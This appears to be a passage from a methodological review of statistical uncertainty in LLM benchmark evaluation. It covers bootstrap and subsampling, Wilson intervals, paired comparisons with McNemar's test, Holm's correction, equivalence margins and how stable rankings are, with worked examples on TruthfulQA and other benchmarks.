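In *SciVQR*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 100 trials each of subsampling and the bootstrap on eight models to test their benchmark of 3,254 illustrated science questions. The standard deviations were 0.78 to 1.33 points for subsampling and 0.63 to 0.89 for the bootstrap. They conclude that the evaluation is robust.

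The formulas give these figures without any trials. For example, OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 79.2% of the English questions and 69.1% of the Chinese ones, or 77.4% of the whole set. The predicted standard deviation is √(0.774 × 0.226 / 3,254), or 0.73 percentage points, exactly the bootstrap figure that Guo and colleagues report for o1. Their subsampling figures fit draws of roughly 1,100 questions, a third of the set. The deviations are small because SciVQR is large, and any benchmark of its size with similar scores would have produced much the same ones, whatever the quality of its questions. Subsampling gave larger deviations than the bootstrap because each subsample was smaller than the full set.

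Smaller benchmarks move more. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, compared two models' scores on two partitions of three benchmarks. They had matched the partitions by difficulty. The gaps between partitions, in points, were:

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.25 | 5.51 |
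| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 1.84 | 3.21 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that consistency depends on the benchmark. The number of questions probably explains much of this. HumanEval has only 164 problems. If each partition held half of them, the difference between two random halves would have a standard deviation of about 4 points at DeepSeek's score of roughly 93%, so a gap of 5.51 points would not be unusual. Each gap is also the range of only two scores (K = 2), which is weak evidence of how stable a benchmark is.

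*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tests probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal state whether it will answer a question correctly or decline to answer. It reports a different quantity from a model's own score: how many points more accurate a probe is than the best classifier that sees only features of the question. For each of 14 combinations of dataset, model and prediction task, Kazei drew 30 subsamples with equal numbers from the two classes, such as right and wrong answers, and retrained every classifier on each subsample. For Qwen3-4B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the probe's advantage averaged 5.8 points but ranged from 2.3 to 11.6.

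A 95% interval is usually formed from repeated draws by cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5%. With 30 draws, 2.5% is less than one draw, so the interval runs from the minimum to the maximum. Kazei therefore calls it a range and notes that it doesn't measure the uncertainty from having these particular items. In ten of the 14 combinations the range excluded zero, which suggests a real advantage. But when Kazei resampled the items with a bootstrap, two results for Llama 3.2 3B were consistent with no advantage, even though their subsample ranges were entirely positive. Treating those ranges as confidence intervals would therefore have made a reader too confident.

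### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

The discussion so far has treated the model's result on each item as fixed, but a model that samples its answers may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the model's answers.

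Suppose the model passes item i with probability q_i, and let p be the average of these probabilities. Then the variance of a single result is

p(1 − p) = variance of q_i across items + average of q_i(1 − q_i)

The first term on the right is the data variance and the second is the prediction variance. For right-or-wrong items, the total depends only on p, so anything that reduces one part without changing the score must increase the other. Wang found a similar trade-off in the differences between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2, and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, where sampling is more random, but the total was about the same.

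Lowering the temperature is a poor way to make a score more precise. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets the same half of the questions right every time and the other half wrong. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged.

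Averaging k answers to each question divides the prediction variance by k. In the same example, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. At n = 200, a two-thirds reduction would lower the standard error for the wider population from 3.5 points to 2.0. When a model answers in a single token, with no written reasoning, the evaluator can get the full reduction from one pass by using the probability of the correct answer as the score. Miller recommends this where possible, and otherwise several answers per question at the normal temperature.

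Prediction noise also limits how much the finite-population correction reduces the error. When subsamples are drawn from stored results, each item's pass or fail is fixed, so the correction shrinks the whole variance. But to estimate the model's average score on the bank over many runs, the correction should apply only to the data variance. In Miller's example at the higher temperature, with 200 stored results from a bank of 817, correcting the whole variance would give a standard error of 3.1 points, while the actual standard error is 3.4. Even a run on all 817 questions would have a standard error of 1.4 points, because the model would answer some questions differently in another run.

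At temperature 0 the prediction noise is much smaller, though not zero. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, gave 22 models a sample of 500 multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions at temperature 0. When Kim repeated some of the requests, 3–4% of the chosen options changed. The requests went through a service that can route them to different providers, so the hardware or model version may have differed between attempts. Yang and colleagues note that differences in hardware and numerical precision can change a model's output even when it always picks the most probable token.

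Switching options changes a result only if one of the two is correct, so at most 3–4% of the results changed. If changes on different questions are independent, the prediction variance is no more than about 0.02, compared with a total variance of 0.238 for the 61.1% cell. The corresponding standard error is at most about 1 point on 200 items and 0.5 points on all 817. So at temperature 0, the choice of questions accounts for more than 90% of the variance in a TruthfulQA score.

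Rerunning the same questions therefore measures only a small part of the uncertainty. Wang criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 computer tasks, for basing their confidence intervals on the variation between reruns. Such intervals are appropriate only if no other questions matter, as in a driving test with a published question list.

Comparing only the total scores of repeated runs is also an inefficient way to measure prediction noise. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions that a model passes half the time, and estimated the prediction variance in two ways. The first used the variance of the five total scores. The second took the variance of the five results on each question and averaged it over the 100 questions. Both estimates are correct on average, but the first had about 500 times the variance of the second. The first is typically off by about 70%,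 and the second by about 3%.

The more precise estimate assumes that answers to different questions vary independently, which is not always true. Yang and colleagues ran ten rounds of GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-14B, averaging ten complete runs for each round's score. The standard deviation between rounds was 4.25 points, but independent answers to the benchmark's 198 questions could have produced at most about 1.1. Something must have shifted many answers in the same direction within a round, which a question-by-question calculation would have missed. An evaluator with several complete runs should compare the spread of their scores with the question-by-question estimate, because a large gap points to a problem with the runs themselves.

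### Intervals for small samples and extreme scores

The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results has a roughly normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true pass rate. They drew true pass rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and simulated results on 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time.

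Most of the shortfall comes from scores near 0 or 100%, where the distribution is lopsided and the estimated standard error can be far too small. If a model passes every question, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width at all. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, and for x passes out of n it is

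(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4), with z = 1.96

The Bayesian alternative initially treats all pass rates as equally likely. After x passes and n − x failures, the pass rate follows a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Passes | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 122 of 200 | 54.2–67.8% | 54.1–67.5% |
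| 95 of 100 | 90.7–99.3% | 88.8–97.8% |
| 24 of 24 | 100–100% | 86.2–100% |
| 3 of 3 | 100–100% | 43.9–100% |

For a score of 122 out of 200, the choice makes no practical difference. It matters more for a strong model tested on 100 questions, and most of all for category scores. A perfect score on TruthfulQA's 24 History questions is compatible with a true rate of 87%, and a perfect score on three questions is compatible with one of 50%.

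Miller accepts the normal interval when there are many questions, and Wang puts the threshold at about 100. Bowyer and colleagues reject any fixed threshold, because the number of questions needed varies from case to case and is hard to know in advance. They argue that the alternatives to the normal interval take no more work and are no worse in large samples. This seems right for single scores, and an evaluator may as well use the Wilson interval every time. All of these intervals are for the score on the wider population of questions, and they assume that the questions are not in related groups. For the full-bank score, multiplying the half-width by √(1 − n/N) is a reasonable approximation. With 200 of 817 questions, this reduces the half-width from 6.8 points to 5.9.

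### Rates that count only some of the items

Some benchmarks report a rate over only some of the questions, and the model's answers determine which ones. For example, AA-Omniscience takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and reports the fraction on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

If a model answers 61.1% of questions correctly, a run of 200 leaves about 78 that it doesn't answer correctly, and these form the denominator for the rate at which it guesses. In 95% of samples, the denominator falls between about 64 and 91. If the model guesses on half of the 78, the rate has a standard error of √(0.25/78), or 5.7 points, compared with 3.4 for the accuracy from the same run. The 95% Wilson interval for the rate is 39 to 61%.

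The problem grows as models improve. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly leaves only about 20 questions in the denominator, which raises the standard error to 11 points. Measuring a strong model's guessing rate precisely therefore takes many more questions than measuring its accuracy.

A bootstrap or a repeated draw handles this correctly if the evaluator recalculates both the numerator and the denominator each time. The common mistake is to use the full n in the standard error, which here would give 3.5 points. Bowyer and colleagues studied the F1 score, a related measure that combines two such rates. They found that bootstrap intervals were again too narrow in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian interval based on the counts in each category. With equal prior weight on every mix of correct, wrong and declined answers, the guessing rate has a beta posterior distribution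 whose parameters are the number of wrong answers plus one and the number of declined answers plus one.

An accuracy score becomes a conditional rate when the evaluator drops questions with missing or unreadable answers. Kim kept only the TruthfulQA questions to which all 22 models had given a readable answer, which left 400 of the 500. The 13 models with no missing answers were 19 points more accurate on the kept questions than on the dropped ones, so they scored about 4 points higher on the 400 than on all 500. Randomly drawing 400 of the 500 would typically have moved their scores by about 1 point. Drawing further subsamples from the 400 would not reveal the 4-point difference, because the 400 exclude the dropped questions, which were harder on average.

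## When two configurations count as tied

In Sun's comparison, self-critique raises Llama-3-8B-Instruct's TruthfulQA score from 61.1% to 64.1%. The model answers as it would with greedy decoding, then criticizes and revises that answer. Both scores come from the same 817 questions, and the original and revised answers usually pass or fail together. The three-point gap is therefore more precise than it would seem from the scores' separate standard errors. Each is about 1.7 points for the wider population of questions, which could make the gap look like noise.

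### Why both cells need the same items

Under Sun's original judge, the self-critique and greedy decoding answers both pass on 456 items and both fail on 250. Only the self-critique answer passes on 68 items, and only the greedy answer passes on 43. These 111 discordant items make up 13.6% of the bank. Self-critique passes 25 more items than greedy decoding, a net gain of 3.1 percentage points.

To get the standard error of the gap, give each item +1 if only the first cell passes it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they agree. The average of these values is δ, the difference between the two scores. Their squares are 1 on discordant items and 0 elsewhere, so the squares average d, the discordant share. The variance is the average square minus the squared average, which makes the paired standard error

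√((d − δ²) / n)

For self-critique, the paired standard error is √((0.1359 − 0.0009) / 817), or 1.3 points. The unpaired formula, √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which Miller gives for models that ran on separate samples of questions, yields 2.4 points because it ignores the correlation of 0.71 between the two cells' results. The choice changes the conclusion, because the unpaired 95% interval for the gap (−1.6 to +7.7 points) includes zero and the paired interval (+0.5 to +5.6) does not.

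Three methods have win and loss counts against greedy decoding on all 817 items:

| Method | Wins | Losses | Difference (points) | Paired standard error | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | 68 | 43 | +3.1 | 1.3 | +0.5 to +5.6 | .022 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 61 | 53 | +1.0 | 1.3 | −1.5 to +3.5 | .512 |
| TRACE-LD | 72 | 88 | −2.0 | 1.5 | −4.9 to +1.1 | .236 |

Sun computed the intervals with a bootstrap that resamples items and keeps each pair of results together. The formula reproduces these intervals to within 0.1 points.

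Pairing matters just as much for subsamples. If both cells run on the same random 200 items, the gap between self-critique and greedy decoding has a standard deviation of 2.3 points around its full-bank value. If each cell gets its own random 200, the standard deviation rises to 4.2 points, and greedy decoding scores higher about 22% of the time, compared with 7% when the items are shared.

Two published scores are not enough to calculate the paired standard error. Configurations with scores of 61.1% and 64.1% could disagree on as few as 3% of the items or as many as 75%, which puts the standard error anywhere between 0.6 and 3.0 points. Real pairs do differ widely. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares neighbouring models in a ranking on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of 12,032 questions. The second and third models were 1.7 points apart, and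 their results had a correlation of 0.93. The fifth and sixth were 1.9 points apart, but their results had a correlation of only 0.45. These figures imply standard errors of about 0.16 and 0.47 points. Readers can calculate the standard error themselves if researchers also publish the win and loss counts.

### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar's 1947 test for paired results uses only the discordant items. If two cells are equally good on the wider population of questions, each discordant item is equally likely to favour either one. Here, 68 of the 111 discordant items favoured self-critique. If the two cells were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would have a probability of .022, which is the exact p value in the table.

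An approximate version of the test uses the statistic (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of wins and c the number of losses. This statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The value is 25² / 111, or 5.6, for self-critique, 0.6 for temperature 0.3, and 1.6 for TRACE-LD.

The test does not use the 706 items on which self-critique and greedy decoding agree. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this property to test with fewer questions whether a faster version of a model has lost accuracy. They show that removing the items on which both versions agree leaves the strength of the evidence unchanged, so they recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to change from right to wrong or back. Dropping them would be a bad idea for an evaluator who also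 wants to report the score.

The exact and approximate versions of the test can give p-values on opposite sides of the 5% threshold. Kotawala found two models 0.46 points apart on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings. The chi-square version gave p = .049 and the exact version gave p = .054. This difference comes only from the choice of version, so an evaluator should choose one in advance and treat a result this close to the threshold as borderline. The exact version is easy to compute and is the safer default when there are few discordant items. *evalci*, the software library in Chandrahas (2026), switches to it when there are fewer than 25 such items.

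### Holm's correction for several comparisons

Sun tested 15 methods against the same greedy baseline. If no method had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p value below .05 would be 54%. Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive across all the comparisons at 5% or less. The shared baseline makes the tests related, but the correction remains valid in that case.

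To apply the procedure, the evaluator sorts the m p values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with .05/m, the next with .05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. That p value and all later ones are not significant. Equivalently, the evaluator can multiply the sorted p values by m, m − 1 and so on, raise any result that is smaller than the one before it to match, and compare these adjusted p values with .05.

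For the three comparisons above, the adjusted values are:

- self-critique: 3 × .022 = .066
- TRACE-LD: 2 × .236 = .472
- temperature 0.3: 1 × .512 = .512

Self-critique's gain is therefore significant by itself but not after the correction. Sun reports the p values as unadjusted and calls the effect nominal. Adding a fourth comparison would not necessarily raise self-critique's adjusted p value. A prompt that tells the model to reason like a fact-checker scored 80.2% on the same 817 items, 19.1 points above greedy decoding, with an interval of 15.7 to 22.5. Sun keeps it out of the main comparison because the prompt mentions common beliefs, which are what TruthfulQA tests. If it were included, its p value would be tiny and would be the one multiplied by four, so self-critique's adjusted value would stay at .066.

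The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the write-up. A ranking of nine models implies 36 comparisons, even if readers mostly look at the eight between neighbours. Chandrahas compared nine models' published scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and applied Holm's correction to all 36 comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests were unpaired because only total scores were available. A paired analysis would probably have left fewer gaps undecided.

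### How often a smaller run changes the winner

The win and loss counts are enough to calculate how often a random subsample would reverse the order of two cells. For self-critique, the bank contains 68 wins, 43 losses and 706 items on which the methods agree. The probability that a simple random draw of n items includes exactly w wins and l losses is

C(68, w) × C(43, l) × C(706, n − w − l) / C(817, n)

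where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding this up over every combination with w < l gives the chance that greedy decoding comes out ahead, and adding it up over w = l gives the chance of an exact tie.

A normal approximation needs only a calculator. For n = 200:

1. The expected net number of wins is 200 × 25/817, or 6.1.
2. Its standard deviation is 200 × √(0.135/200 × 617/816), or 4.5. The factor 617/816 is the finite-population correction.
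3. The order reverses if the net number is −1 or lower. Since the number is always whole, the cut-off goes halfway between −1 and 0, at −0.5. That is (−0.5 − 6.1) / 4.5 = −1.47 standard deviations from the mean, and a normal variable falls below that 7% of the time.
4. Moving the cut-off to +0.5 gives 10.7%, so exact ties make up the remaining 3.5% or so.

The same steps for the other methods and sample sizes give:

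| Method, with full-bank difference | 100 items: reversed / tied | 200 items: reversed / tied | 300 items: reversed / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique, +3.1 | 15% / 8% | 7% / 4% | 3% / 2% |
| Temperature 0.3, +1.0 | 34% / 11% | 30% / 8% | 25% / 7% |
| TRACE-LD, −2.0 | 28% / 9% | 21% / 6% | 15% / 4% |

An evaluator with 100 items would therefore miss self-critique's lead in almost a quarter of draws. Temperature 0.3 leads by only eight items, so even samples of 300 items give the wrong order a quarter of the time.

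These percentages all go to zero as n approaches 817, even for temperature 0.3, whose lead may well not exist on other questions.

A small run estimates TRACE-LD's difference from greedy decoding much less precisely than the full benchmark does. The interval runs from −13.0 to +5.0 on the first 100 questions and from −4.9 to +1.1 on all 817. The second interval is a third as wide, about what the formula predicts for eight times as many questions.

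Sun also reports a gain of 12.0 points for self-critique on the first 100 questions, but that run used a different prompt from the full run, so the drop from +12.0 to +3.1 does not show the effect of adding questions. On the first 200 questions, the full run's prompt scored 65.5%, while another critique-and-revise prompt scored 73.5%. The wording alone can evidently account for a gap of that size. The choice of questions is a much less likely explanation, because with the full run's prompt, a random draw of 100 questions would show a gain of at least 12 points less than 1% of the time.

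### Rules for calling a tie

"Tied" can mean at least four things. Two cells may have equal scores. The winner may change from one subsample to another. The interval for the difference may contain zero. Or the difference may be too small to matter, which requires a margin that the evaluator fixed beforehand. Applied to the three comparisons with greedy decoding, these rules give different answers:

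| Rule | Self-critique | Temperature 0.3 | TRACE-LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal wins and losses on all 817 items | Not tied | Not tied | Not tied |
| Order reverses in at least 5% of draws of 200 | Tied | Tied | Tied |
| 95% interval contains zero | Not tied | Tied | Tied |
| 90% interval lies within ±5 points | Not tied | Tied | Tied |
| 90% interval lies within ±2 points | Not tied | Not tied | Not tied |

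Depending on the rule, none, two or all three of the methods tie with greedy decoding.

Equal scores are weak evidence that two configurations are equally good, and no evidence that they behave the same way. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on one task. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. In the most extreme case, on 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right. The score difference is zero, but its 95% interval extends about 8 points on either side.

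The result of the changing-winner rule depends on how many draws there are and how many items each contains. Self-critique's lead reverses in 7% of draws of 200, so an evaluator who makes five draws has a 31% chance of seeing at least one reversal, and one who makes 20 has a 77% chance. Three draws all put temperature 0.3 ahead about 24% of the time, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a stable result. Reporting the share of draws that reverse is better than reporting whether any did. Saying what changed between the draws also helps. In Singh's own experiment, two compression methods swapped places in five of eight comparisons, but the questions stayed the same and the text used to calibrate the compression changed.

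An interval that contains zero means only that the data don't show which configuration is better. With few questions, almost every comparison produces such an interval. TRACE-LD's interval on the first 100 questions contains zero, but it is also compatible with a loss of 13 points. If such results counted as evidence of equivalence, testing on fewer questions would make two methods more likely to be judged equivalent.

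Only the margin rule supports a claim of equivalence, and only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Temperature 0.3's gap of 1.0 point is well within ±2 points, but its 90% interval runs from −1.2 to +3.1, so a gap of 3 points remains plausible. The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), which must reject both the possibility that the first cell is better by the margin or more and the possibility that it is worse by that much. Running each test at the 5% level is the same as requiring the 90% interval to fall inside the margin, which is why the rule uses a 90% interval instead of the usual 95%.

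Choosing the margin after seeing the results makes the test uninformative, since some margin will always be wide enough to call two configurations tied. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found that none had stated a margin in advance. A margin also needs a reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used ±5 points for the 28 pairs within one group of eight models, because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points. It also repeated the tests at ±3 and ±7. For methods that change a TruthfulQA score by one to three points, a margin of 5 would be too wide. TRACE-LD would count as equivalent to greedy decoding even though the interval includes a loss of 4.5 points, which is more than self-critique gained.

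Two configurations can also be statistically equivalent and still differ significantly. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether each model's scores in the two languages were equivalent within a margin of ±10 points. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed. For four of them, the scores also differed significantly under McNemar's test, by at most 4.8 points. Both results hold because the differences were real but smaller than the margin.

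### Counting ties in a grid

"Tie cell" has no standard definition, and neither "tie" nor "cell" has a fixed meaning. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), a cell is one model's answer to one question, and it is a near tie if the model gives its two most likely answer letters almost the same probability. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) applies "tie" to a single model on one task. A model wins if its average score minus one standard deviation is higher than every other model's average, loses if another model beats it by the same rule, and is otherwise tied. If a cell is one configuration with its score, a tie is between two cells, so an evaluator should count tied pairs.

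M cells on one benchmark form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and a count of ties means little without that total and the rule for calling a tie. Rounding also affects the count. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a comparison of AI research agents, rounds scores to three decimals and finds ties in 4 of 168 pairs on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on another. The second count excludes a task on which five entries had perfect scores, which would have added 10 ties. On TruthfulQA, rounding to whole percentages can hide a difference of up to eight questions, which is as large as temperature 0.3's lead. Smaller samples also produce more exact ties by chance (8 to 11% at n = 100).

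In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) compare pairs of models on TruthfulQA under 48 combinations of prompt, decoding, examples and scoring. For each pair, they count the configurations in which the first model scores higher, the second scores higher, or the two tie exactly. They measure instability as the smaller of the first two counts divided by the total, so ties never count as reversals. To rank three models in a complete order, however, they break ties alphabetically, which makes the ranking reproducible but orders tied models only by name.

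An evaluator who counts undecided comparisons should keep them apart from equivalent ones. Singh's counts show how different the two are:

| Result, out of 1,707 comparisons | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent within ±2 points | 121 | 7% |
| Significantly different by McNemar's test | 390 | 23% |
| Neither | 1,207 | 71% |

The rows add up to 1,718, which suggests that 11 comparisons were both equivalent and significantly different. The data support equivalence in only 121 cases, but counting every non-significant result as a tie would give more than 1,300.

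Stricter rules for declaring a winner leave more pairs undecided. Kotawala compared five models on four benchmarks, giving 40 pairs, and called a pair resolved only if the gap was at least 2.8 standard errors. Self-critique's gain is 2.4 standard errors, so it would be unresolved despite its p value of .022. Eleven pairs were unresolved: all seven with gaps of up to 2 points, four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points, and none with larger gaps. Correcting for the 40 comparisons raised the number to 14. Among the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, four of nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved, and this rose to six when Kotawala accounted for how a gap between two models can come mostly from a few subjects.

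Ties also don't sort configurations into groups of equals, because two configurations can tie with a third but not with each other. Greedy decoding ties with temperature 0.3 because the interval for their difference contains zero. Self-critique leads temperature 0.3 by 17 items, or 2.1 points. If those two disagree on about 14% of the items, as each does with greedy decoding, the interval for their difference would run from about −0.5 to +4.6 points, which is also a tie. Yet self-critique and greedy decoding are not tied. A table that gives tied configurations the same rank would have to contradict at least one of these pairwise results.

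### Near ties when the mix of questions changes

A random subsample keeps roughly the same mix of questions as the bank. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) tested what happens to close pairs when the mix changes systematically. In educational testing, an item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if some groups do better on it than others of the same overall ability. Here the groups are model families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

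Zheng and Yang used item-by-item results on five benchmarks and split the people and organizations that had uploaded the models into two halves. Using one half's models, they selected the 50% of items with the least DIF within each topic and difficulty level, then weighted those items so that topics and difficulty levels counted as much as before. They scored the other half's models on these items, then repeated the process with the halves swapped. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random subsets with the same number of items from each topic and difficulty level.

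Overall, the rankings barely changed. The rank correlation with the full benchmark, where 1 means an identical order, was between .900 and .948, and only 2.5 to 4.2% of all pairs from different families reversed. Pairs within one point of each other were much less stable:

| Benchmark | Items | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on random subsets (median) | Reversed on low-DIF items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
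| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 4,533 | 11.4% | 30.9% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 3,235 | 16.3% | 40.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 308 | 18.5% | 47.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,761 | 2,226 | 25.2% | 42.1% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 5,574 | 34.7% | 33.8% |

The random subsets show the instability that repeated stratified draws would reveal. This instability is greatest on WinoGrande, the smallest benchmark, where choosing items by DIF made no further difference. On the other four benchmarks, choosing items by DIF raised the reversal rate among near-tied pairs 17 to 29 points above that of the random subsets. A reversal rate from random draws can therefore greatly understate how many pairs a different selection of questions would reverse.

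The effect does not depend on the one-point cut-off. When Zheng and Yang included all pairs within five points, 15 to 24% of them reversed on low-DIF items from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 3 to 6% on random subsets. The size of the effect is less certain, because a different statistical model of ability reduced the excess on the four benchmarks to between 7.5 and 23.1 percentage points. Near-tied pairs from the same family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often on low-DIF items than on random subsets, so differences between families do not explain the whole effect.

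The low-DIF order is not necessarily the right one. Families may differ on an item because of a real difference in ability that the statistical adjustment missed, and Zheng and Yang inferred the families from the models' names. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so the results do not point to a bias that removing items would fix. The results also show that a lead of less than a point often depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include.

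Zheng and Yang did not test TruthfulQA, which has even fewer items than WinoGrande. Temperature 0.3's one-point lead over greedy decoding would reverse in about 20% of random half-samples of TruthfulQA's 817 items, before accounting for any change in the mix of questions.

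## Measuring whether a whole ranking holds

A ranking of 15 methods contains 105 pairwise orders, and a new draw of questions usually reverses a few of them. Researchers tend to summarize these changes in one number, most often a rank correlation. That number depends on how far apart the scores are and how much of the question bank each draw includes. The rank correlation can be 0.96 even when the top two methods are about equally likely to place first.

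### Six measures on a toy ranking

Suppose five models score 75, 74, 60, 41 and 40% on a full question bank, so their order is A, B, C, D, E. A random draw easily reverses the two one-point gaps but almost never the others. Four draws might give these orders:

| Draw | Order | Kendall's tau with the full bank | Spearman's rho with the full bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | B A C D E | 0.8 | 0.9 |
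| 3 | A B C E D | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | B A C E D | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models form ten pairs. Draw 2 reverses one of them, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau)/2, which makes tau the easiest of these measures to interpret. The usual version for tied scores, tau-b, leaves tied pairs out of the count and adjusts the denominator. A draw in which A and B tie has a tau-b of 0.95.

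Spearman's rho uses the distance that each model moves. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and M is the number of models, then without ties

rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / (M(M² − 1))

In draw 2, A and B each move one place, so Σd² = 2 and rho = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Rho is usually higher than tau for the same two rankings, so a rho from one study is not comparable to a tau from another.

Kendall's W measures agreement among all K draws at once, without using the full-bank order. The evaluator adds up each model's ranks over the draws and takes S, the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean. Then

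W = 12 S / (K²(M³ − M))

The rank totals here are 6, 6, 12, 18 and 18, so S = 144 and W = 0.9. W is 1 if every draw gives the same order. Random orders give an average W of 1/K, so with four draws, a W of 0.25 indicates no more agreement than expected by chance.

*Benchmark²*, a study of benchmark quality, takes 100 draws and defines a stability score as the average tau between pairs of them. The four toy draws form six pairs with an average tau of 0.73. If 100 draws produced the same four orders equally often, the average would be 0.80.

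The last two measures are shares of draws. One draw in four (25%) has exactly the same order as the full bank, and two in four (50%) keep A in first place. The toy ranking has an average rho of 0.90 and an average tau of 0.80.

Rankings from two draws normally agree less with each other than with the full bank's ranking, because both draws are noisy. If each draw has a 10% chance of reversing the full bank's order for a pair of models, two independent draws rank that pair differently 18% of the time.

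### How distant models hide unstable neighbours

If we add five much weaker models that never change places with each other or with the first five, the average tau rises from 0.80 to 0.96 and the average rho from 0.90 to 0.99. A and B still swap in half of the draws, and so do D and E. The averages rise because the new models add 35 pairs whose order never changes, so the two unstable pairs count for less.

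The share of draws with an identical order has the opposite weakness, because it can be low even when no model moves by more than a place or two. If each of the nine neighbouring pairs in a ranking of ten models swaps in 10% of draws, independently of the others, only about 39% of draws (0.9⁹) reproduce the whole order, although the average tau is 0.96. Much longer rankings would almost never be reproduced exactly.

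First-place retention depends only on the top of the ranking, so including weak models does not inflate it. It is the most useful of the six measures for choosing one model. For the rest of the ranking, reporting the reversal rate separately for pairs with a small gap is helpful, as Zheng and Yang did for pairs within one point. In the toy ranking, the reversal rate is 50% for pairs with a small gap and 10% for all pairs.

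### Why agreement rises with the share of items kept

A draw that includes every item gives the same ranking as the full benchmark, so tau and rho are 1 however poor the questions are. Agreement therefore rises with draw size partly because larger draws share more items with the full benchmark, regardless of how well the benchmark separates the models.

The size of this effect follows from the variance of a gap between two models. Let σ² be the variance of the item-by-item difference. Over draws of n items from N, the gap varies around its full-bank value with a variance of about

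σ² (1/n − 1/N)

When n questions are drawn without replacement from a bank of N, the gap between two models' scores varies around its full-bank value with a variance of σ²(1/n − 1/N), where σ² is the variance of the per-question score difference. The full-bank gap, as an estimate for the wider population of questions, has a variance of σ²/N. The first variance is N/n − 1 times the second, so they are equal when n is half of N. Across draws of half the bank, the gap's standard deviation therefore equals its standard error on a full run. Larger draws move the gap less, so they understate the uncertainty of the full-bank order.

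The comparison between temperature 0.3 and greedy decoding, with 61 wins and 53 losses on 817 items, gives an example:

| Items drawn | Share of the bank | Movement of the gap, in full-run standard errors | Draws that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 1.76 | 30% |
| 408 | 50% | 1.00 | 20% |
| 490 | 60% | 0.82 | 16% |
| 735 | 90% | 0.33 | 1% |
| 817 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The order holds in 99% of draws that use 90% of the items, even though the p value for this comparison is .512. Bootstrap samples of all 817 items reverse the order about 21% of the time, which is close to the rate for half-size draws.

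An evaluator can also split the question bank at random into two halves and compare the rankings from each. The halves share no questions, so overlap can't inflate the agreement between them. In about 40% of splits, their rankings disagree on whether temperature 0.3 or greedy decoding is better.

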